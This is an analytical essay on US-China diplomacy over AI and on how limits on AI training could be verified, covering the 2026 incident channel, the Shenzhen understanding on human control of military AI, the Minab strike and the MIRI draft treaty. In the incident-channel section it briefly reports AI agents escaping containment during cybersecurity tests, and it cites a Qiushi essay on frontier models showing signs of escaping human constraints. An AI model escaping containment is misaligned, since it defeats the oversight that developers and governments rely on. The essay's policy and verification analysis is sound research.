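In October 2023 Henry Kissinger and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in Foreign Affairs. They considered the United States and China the only two AI superpowers and thought the time for agreeing on guidelines would be short. They wanted President Biden and President Xi to discuss in person the dangers of AI and what each was doing at home to prevent catastrophic uses of it. They also proposed an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists. These immediate proposals were nearly all for talks, and none set limits on AI. An international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency might follow much later.

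Biden and Xi met in California a month later and agreed to start government talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round.

Diplomacy continued in other channels, however. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS describes this as the result of a year of grinding diplomacy. Both governments included the point in their public accounts, so each can quote it back to the other.

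Neither leader gave up much by making the promise, since neither is known to have wanted a machine that could start a nuclear war. The promise also covers only the final decision. A president who personally orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported incoming missiles would have kept it. Stokes and Remler therefore want experts from both countries to work out what human control would require in practice.

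### The September 2026 agreement

President Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in South Korea in October 2025. According to CNAS, China suggested AI as an area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth.

The United States and China discussed AI again in September 2026. The dialogue was part of the eighth round of their economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Both men are close to their leaders and can offer concessions on other issues, advantages the diplomats in Geneva lacked. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now stall talks about AI safety.

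Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents as the seventh outcome. The dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of AI, and its next session would be in November. Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

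The White House announced the same dialogue and channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, Stan reports, Washington had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Under that standard, American officials might see no reason to tell Beijing about an AI agent that escaped containment but did no damage abroad. Chinese officials might want to know about it, because the next agent might get further. CNAS reports elsewhere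 that four American companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. Companies would also have to tell Washington about an escape before Washington could tell anyone else.

The Trump administration has been careful to limit what it agreed to. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, supported the dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

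The military memorandum is still only a plan, but it may eventually matter more than the AI channel if the accident involves a weapon, because it would connect the people who command the forces. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, calls the one-page Chinese statement light on details. She also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the current stability depend less on the two leaders.

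### Two accounts of Shenzhen

According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the next summit to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such an exchange would have gone beyond a hotline into shared standards.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes three quite different versions of the rule from that interview: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single lorry by itself would break the first rule but perhaps neither of the others.

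The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's own position rather than an agreement between the two leaders. Perhaps Xi accepted the military point only in private, or perhaps Bessent described a general remark as an agreement. Either way, the Lima statement is stronger evidence, because both governments published it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

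It is also unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. Neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's report mentions it. On 24 November, a caption to a commentary by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, a Chinese news site, still described the session as planned for that month. The leaders' conversation may have replaced it.

Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting near Miami. According to AsiaOne, they still have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. AI may come up, but a wider agreement is unlikely there because Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

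### A human in charge at Minab

During the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets. According to Newsweek, Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

The role of AI in the Minab strike is disputed. In November Newsweek cited press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir saw no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude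 had played. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

The case is still a useful test of the Shenzhen understanding, because none of these accounts involves a machine attacking on its own. If the intelligence was out of date, a person probably approved the strike based on a bad file. If officers ignored warnings, people in the process could have stopped it. Even if they relied too much on AI, they were still formally in charge. The strike would apparently have satisfied all three of Bessent's versions.

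Speed makes real human control harder. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Twenty officers working in parallel around the clock could still have spent almost half an hour on each, and officers may have prepared many of the targets months earlier. But a system that produces targets faster than people can check them creates pressure to trust it.

Armed forces knew about this problem long before current AI. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet over the Iraqi border, killing both crew. The battery had human operators, but its software wrongly classified the jet as an enemy missile. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot system was too automatic and that its crews had learned to trust it. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's suggestion "automation bias".

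A more useful protocol would therefore describe what the human has to do. It might require that a named officer check how old the intelligence is, see the evidence behind the machine's recommendation, and have the time and authority to reject it. Governments could compare their procedures without revealing any targets, but they would find it much harder to compare how carefully officers follow them during a war.

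### Wider declarations on military AI

The United States has already promised some of this in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023. The declaration commits governments to test military AI, supervise it at a senior level and train its users to resist automation bias. According to CNAS, 54 other countries support it, but China is not among them. The declaration is not binding, and the final version omits an early draft's clause on human control of nuclear weapons.

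Support has weakened for a second effort, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that the Netherlands and South Korea started. The United States and China both supported the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the plan from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

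The UN General Assembly has also passed several non-binding resolutions on AI. In 2024 it adopted an American resolution on safe civilian AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology, and each government co-sponsored the other's. In December 2024 it passed a resolution asking governments for their views on military AI, and only Russia and North Korea voted against it. Countries seem willing to agree on AI when the text is general, but the United States and China, whose behaviour matters most, have been less willing to sign detailed rules for their armed forces.

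In 2025 China also proposed a new institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi promoted at a regional summit that autumn. It would probably be based in Shanghai, and would coordinate AI rules and help developing countries gain access to the technology. The Trump administration is unlikely to join, given that Kratsios objects to anything that looks like global governance.

### What China wants from the talks

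Chinese officials give several reasons for talking. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen stressed safety and human control. In September the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of using the dialogue to prevent misuse and abuse, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that the government has also called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI. This last reason concerns development more than danger, and fits China's long-standing complaint about American technology barriers.

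In November 2026 Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI worldwide. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could even threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

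The essay is better evidence of concern than a speech to foreign diplomats, because the journal's main readers are party officials. It doesn't commit the government to anything, though, and a party that fully believed it might conclude that China should lead the effort to govern AI. Still, the essay weakens the claim that Chinese officials talk about catastrophic risk only to distract Americans.

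Critics such as Dodge and Hochberg suspect China of wanting to slow the United States down, spread AI to its allies and break any rules it accepts. These suspicions make more sense for a cap on training, which would slow the leader, or an organisation for sharing technology, which would help the countries behind. An incident channel would do neither, so a government that wanted only to catch up would gain little from it. China may want the equal status that such talks would bring, or a forum in which to complain about chip controls, but it could still want to avoid an accidental war.

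Stokes and Remler accept that China might withdraw from talks or use them to grandstand. They think the United States would then at least look like the responsible side. This is a minor benefit, and China could also portray Washington as irresponsible, since it announced tighter chip controls three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen.

### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel" of leading states and firms would be a more ambitious protocol. They doubt that states would accept inspections of frontier AI, so they want members to make military systems easy to recognise. For this, the volume by Kreps and colleagues mentions separate hardware, particular safety procedures and watermarks that others could verify.

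The laws of war are an older example of common protocols between rivals. They require soldiers to distinguish themselves from civilians and let hospitals display a protective emblem. An army gives up some chances to hide, and in return its own civilians and hospitals are safer.

An ordinary cartel is a group of sellers that cooperate to keep prices high, and its members are always tempted to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe chose the word because their proposal depends on self-interest rather than a universal treaty. According to the volume's editors, companies that met the standards could charge governments more, keep access to valuable markets and use public money to cover the cost of complying. Members could shut out anyone who refused. Since a few firms build the leading models and a few countries control the chip supply, a small group might be enough.

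The main difficulty is that disguise is valuable in war. A navy might prefer hiding missiles on what looks like an ordinary cargo ship to using a clearly marked drone. Soldiers in Ukraine have used cheap civilian drones because they were easy to obtain and adapt. A watermark also has to survive when somebody copies and modifies a model, and owners of open-weight models could remove it. Separate hardware would be harder to fake, but it would cost more and prevent armed forces from using the best commercial systems directly.

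China would need to be a founding member. If American and allied firms wrote the standards first, Beijing would see this as another attempt to exclude it from markets. But American law and policy now aim to keep advanced chips and models away from China, which makes it hard for companies from the two countries to run a common scheme. The editors think the proposal replaces a technical problem that may have no solution with a large political one. Parts of the idea could still start without a cartel. For example, two governments could agree on how an autonomous ship should identify itself by radio.

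### Promises that nobody can enforce

Sceptics say that such protocols are too vague to mean anything and that nobody could punish a government for ignoring them. America's dealings with China support this view. In 2014 the two governments agreed on rules for safe encounters between their ships and aircraft, but in October 2023 the Pentagon published evidence of more than 180 dangerous Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

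CNAS also cites China's poor record on a 2015 agreement about hacking, in which Obama and Xi promised that neither country would support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye saw fewer Chinese intrusions, but the decline had begun in 2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. It may have reinforced a change Beijing was already making for its own reasons, but it did not last.

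Stokes and Remler reply that talks can support deterrence, because they let the United States tell China how it would respond to particular acts. They also doubt that an agreement would constrain the United States more than China, since the American armed forces already have a policy on military AI and could ask China to match it. This reasonably answers people who see talking as weakness, but it does less to show that China would keep its promises.

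Some protocols need little enforcement. Two ships about to collide both want to know which way the other will turn, so each has a reason to follow the rule for which way to turn even if nobody is watching. Rival governments likewise have a reason to warn each other about an escaped AI agent, provided that neither wants it loose. They probably also have a reason to keep nuclear launches under human control, because no leader gains from a machine that might start a nuclear war by mistake.

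Human control of conventional weapons is different because waiting for approval can take too long. Suppose a missile will hit a warship in twenty seconds, and the ship's defences react in two seconds when a computer decides but thirty when an officer has to approve. A captain who required approval would lose the ship. Armed forces already let machines decide in such cases, and the pressure to do so elsewhere will grow as weapons get faster. If the two leaders meant in Shenzhen to exempt actions that are not "major", this may be why. The exemption would also let each government decide what is major.

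Outsiders couldn't easily check compliance either. They can't tell from seeing a strike whether a person approved it, and a government could produce a log with an officer's name on it afterwards. The Minab case suggests that even a genuine approval may not mean much.

Protocols could also become a substitute for stronger action, since a government can point to its hotline while it carries on racing. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, welcomes the incident channel but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would be a step in that direction, though it would leave each country free to release whatever it liked.

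As a smaller improvement, the two governments could define what counts as an incident by listing a few examples, such as an agent that spreads to computers in another country or an autonomous weapon that fires without orders, and set a deadline for reporting each. They could then hold a drill every few months to test whether each side responds. None of this would require inspectors, and a government that repeatedly missed the drills would give the other reason to doubt its other promises.

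## Binding limits on AI and how they could be checked

Unlike a hotline, a binding limit requires each side to give something up, and each would want evidence that the other was doing the same. Most of the serious proposals limit the computing power used to train a model.

### Why the proposals count computing power

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic calculations that the chips perform. An agreement can set a FLOP threshold and require governments to report larger runs, let inspectors examine them or ban them.

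Limiting what models can do would make more sense than limiting compute, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to build. It uses compute thresholds as a proxy because AI safety is still too poorly understood. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, has the wider aim of letting outsiders confirm how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly. Measuring compute can confirm only part of the first of these.

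### A cap, an agency or a joint project

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft a limit in treaty language. It proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the NPT and the ban on chemical weapons. By then the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had expressed support for an AI body like the IAEA.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require cloud companies to check who their customers are. An international agency would track critical components, collect tamper-resistant data from chips, audit data centres in person and perhaps use satellites and energy data to find unauthorised clusters. The paper recommends the IAEA as a model because it exposed Iran's undeclared enrichment and North Korea's false declarations. That record is mixed, since an Iranian opposition group had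 publicised the main enrichment site before inspectors went there, and North Korea built a bomb anyway. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the IAEA's tools with the needs of AI governance one at a time, which is probably more useful than asking whether the whole institution fits.

The IAEA model is weakest after a breach. The agency reports breaches to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. If an AI agency were built the same way, these two countries, which matter most for AI, could block action against themselves, though the agency could punish almost any other country.

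Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes limiting who may build AGI instead of how large a model anyone may train. A single international project would have a monopoly, in law or in practice. It would be modelled on Intelsat, the consortium of governments that began launching communications satellites in the 1960s. Its rules would also make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Members would still need to know that none of them was running a rival project at home, so this approach doesn't avoid the problem of inspection.

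### MIRI's draft treaty

The most developed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team thinks superintelligence could well cause human extinction and wants a halt that might last for decades.

The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of existing models has a separate limit of 10²³. These limits are low enough that the ban would have stopped DeepSeek's R1, which is now nearly two years old and took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

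Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site. Governments would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The team calculates that 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so an unregistered cluster of that size could do little harm. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient.

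American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and give written approval before a monitored run began. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. A technical body would coordinate the work under a council initially made up of the United States and China.

If one country complained about another, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any party could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the others would have promised in advance not to treat this as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters first.

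These rules are strict on paper, but the council decides by consensus, so China could block a search for a secret data centre on its territory, and the United States could do the same. Under the chemical weapons ban, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, though governments have been reluctant to request one. Washington and Beijing would probably have to rely on their own spies and the threat of force instead. A promise not to retaliate for an air strike would be especially hard for a nuclear power to keep.

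MIRI's team acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for this treaty, and sketches a series of smaller steps towards it. In the second step, the United States and China would tell each other about major training runs in advance. This resembles the agreement Daley examines.

### Daley's reference case

Daley deliberately chose a demanding example to work through, an agreement between the United States and China that covers training runs above a set amount of compute. It would work roughly like this:

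1. The two governments agree on the threshold and on which chips count.
2. Each passes laws that make its AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters keep records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.
3. A developer that plans a run above the threshold declares it in advance and accepts monitoring.
4. A technical secretariat that both countries govern compares the records with lists of chips and other evidence.
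5. If something doesn't fit, the secretariat asks for managed access, meaning an inspection with agreed limits on what the inspectors may see.
6. A serious breach leads to consequences that the governments have settled beforehand, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets.

A developer could train a model of any size as long as it declared the run, so the agreement would give warning without imposing a cap. Daley leaves out other countries for simplicity, but a real agreement would need the help of those that host chips and cloud services.

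Each kind of evidence also reveals something else.

| What the secretariat sees | What it helps to check | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of chips | Whether a country has undeclared capacity | How fast the country could mobilise its computing power, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Power use | Whether a site is working about as hard as its operator says | When new models are due, if analysts combine it with satellite images and hiring data |
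| Logs of chip use and network traffic | How large a run was | How a laboratory organises its training, and which sites do national security work |
| Attestation by the hardware | How much computing took place | How often a laboratory runs experiments, and how reliable its chips are |

In attestation, the hardware itself records its use, and outsiders can check the record cryptographically without seeing the training process. Attestation reveals the least of the four methods, but a long series of even very brief reports could show a laboratory's habits.

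### How inspection can add to doubt

Coe and Vaynman had already described the conflict between openness and security. Daley adds that the parts of the problem make each other worse. A government that fears spying gives inspectors less access, so they can't rule out cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the other country point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof, which only closer inspection can meet. This makes the first government more afraid of spying, and the cycle repeats.

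As AI improves, a rival could learn more from the same monitoring records, so a government has to consider what its rival could learn from today's records using the models of five years from now. Better monitoring technology might therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

This feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has shown that it would prevent an AI agreement. The INF negotiators escaped something similar by narrowing the inspections until both sides could accept them. Daley wants to slow the loop but doesn't expect to end it. His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to separate evidence about compliance from a country's other secrets. Researchers have done some of this in six small verification tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that it would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

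He also wants a panel that both sides trust to test claims about loopholes. Otherwise opponents could cite any conceivable way of cheating as proof that the agreement was worthless.

### What inspectors could use

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes using cryptography to avoid the conflict. A computer can reduce any file to a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, which doesn't reveal the file's contents but will no longer match if the file is changed. A data centre would produce these codes for its programs and data as it worked. Later, its operator would send the original files to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the files matched the codes, check whether the work had broken any rules, and report only the result.

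The codes could come from the AI chips or from separate equipment. Some leading chips already have security features that might be good enough, though nobody knows how well they would resist a determined state. New features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. A country would also struggle to prove that the new features had no hidden purpose, since nobody can examine an entire finished advanced chip without destroying it. Separate equipment could be simpler and could come from older factories that both sides could inspect. Engineers might have some of it ready after several months of concentrated work, but installing it everywhere would take longer.

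Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) have since designed equipment of this sort in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and make codes for all the information passing through. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. That is encouraging, but equipment used to check a real agreement would also have to survive years in a building that a rival government controls.

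There has been little testing under hostile conditions. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone only weakly limit hidden computing, but that the limit is much tighter when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

Results like this are a reason to combine several methods, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification. If three independent checks each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, a cheater would escape all three only one time in eight. The advantage shrinks if the checks rely on the same equipment or the same people. Interviews and whistleblower protection are useful partly because they don't depend on equipment, and governments could introduce them quickly.

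In 2025 *Verification for International AI Governance* judged what states could check at the time, and what they could check after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse | Yes, if the sender can tolerate misuse |
| Pool resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
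| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

MIRI's team reported in November 2025 that it knew of no significant progress in the previous year on chips that could securely report how they were being used, and it still expected them to take two to five years to develop. Its draft therefore relies at first on human inspectors on site.

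### What inspectors might miss

A government can show inspectors the data centres it has declared, but it can't easily prove that it has no others. According to MIRI's draft treaty, intelligence agencies can probably find a site with 10,000 or more H100 chips but may not find one with 1,000. Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by counting chips, since any chip they account for can't be in a secret cluster.

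The count would have to be very accurate, though. Suppose a country has a million H100s and inspectors account for 97 percent. The other 30,000 may be broken, lost or hidden. At the speeds MIRI's team assumes, 30,000 chips could reach the draft's upper threshold in about nine hours. A run a hundred times larger would take them more than five weeks, so a higher threshold would be much easier to enforce. Chip counts today are far less accurate than this, as the wide range of estimates for smuggling into China shows.

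More efficient training methods weaken any fixed compute threshold. The draft uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to match existing capabilities might fall by a factor of 60 each year, in which case a hundredfold fall takes about 13 months. If the higher figure is even roughly right, a compute limit needs either constant revision or the draft's ban on research. Verifying a research ban is harder than counting chips. The team would rely on interviews, auditors inside some organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers, and is somewhat reassured by its estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers.

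Developers can also improve a model after training it. The draft concentrates on training partly because the models of August 2025 didn't seem able to advance AI research much. METR's study of Anthropic shows that this has changed. An agreement signed now would probably have to include monitoring of how companies use their existing models, which the team expected to be harder and more intrusive than monitoring for new ones.

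### How much doubt is acceptable

Realists such as Dodge and Hochberg conclude that nobody can verify limits on AI. They are right about many limits, particularly those on what a finished model may do, because inspectors lack the kind of measuring instrument that Fujimoto and Benz describe for missiles.

The usual reply is that inspectors don't have to catch everything. When the US Senate considered the INF Treaty in 1988, Secretary of State George Shultz testified that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that the treaty's several layers of checks were good enough. For AI, Daley wants inspectors to catch "consequential cheating" early enough for the other side to respond. It would be too late to discover a forbidden model after its owner had trained and copied it.

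Speed matters as much as accuracy in detecting violations. In an invented example, inspectors have a 2 percent chance each day of noticing a forbidden run, and the other government needs 30 days to respond. If the run lasts 100 days, inspectors have to notice it in the first 70 to leave time for a response, and the chance of that is 76 percent. If it lasts only 40 days, they have to notice it in the first 10, and the chance falls to 18 percent. If the government had settled its response beforehand and could act in 10 days, inspectors would have 30 days to notice the shorter run, and the chance would rise to 45 percent. The example illustrates why an agreement should include a quick response as well as good sensors.

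Engineers can estimate such probabilities, but governments have to decide whether 76 percent is enough, and they have set very different standards in the past. They spent decades on verification before agreeing to ban chemical weapons, but accepted a ban on biological weapons with no inspectors, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. For AI, politicians would have to decide how large a hidden run inspectors must be able to find, how soon, and with what confidence.

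How reliable verification must be depends on the consequences of missing a violation. Under Daley's agreement, a government that missed one large training run would be caught by surprise, a risk it already faces every day without an agreement. Under MIRI's draft, which is based on the view that a single superintelligence built anywhere could end humanity, one missed project could defeat the agreement's purpose. The same inspectors might therefore be enough for Daley's agreement but not for MIRI's. A supporter of MIRI's draft could still argue that an imperfect halt is safer than an open race, which would be true if MIRI is right about the danger.

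### Why a leader would sign

Daley thinks the leading country will want to give warning of large training runs only if both countries expect to keep developing AI, neither can be confident that a small lead will become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency response to a surprise would be worse than giving up secrecy. If the leader expects its advantage to be decisive, a duty to announce large runs mainly helps the country behind.

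The United States might accept those conditions. It is ahead in AI, but nobody has shown that its lead will be decisive. It might also learn more than it revealed, because journalists, investors and company announcements already expose much of what American laboratories do. China would notice this imbalance too, and might ask for something in return, such as chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that the United States may not need an agreement if export controls and strong security keep it ahead. That approach relies on export controls, which have had gaps so far, and it would not protect against an accident in an American laboratory.

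A halt is harder to justify to the country in the lead. MIRI's team admits that its treaty would give up the American lead, but argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. It expects that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so an American president who shared the team's fears would need China to stop as well. But China might consider the terms unfair. Companies could keep running the models they had already trained, and the best of those are currently American. Chinese developers could not legally train equivalents above the treaty's threshold, so China might think the treaty would freeze the American lead rather than give it up.

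Either government can start work on verification before settling these terms. Each can track its own chips, test monitoring equipment and keep new AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that later inspections would reveal less about those sites. This work costs little compared with the data centres themselves, and a government that delays it until it wants an agreement may have to wait years before it can check compliance.
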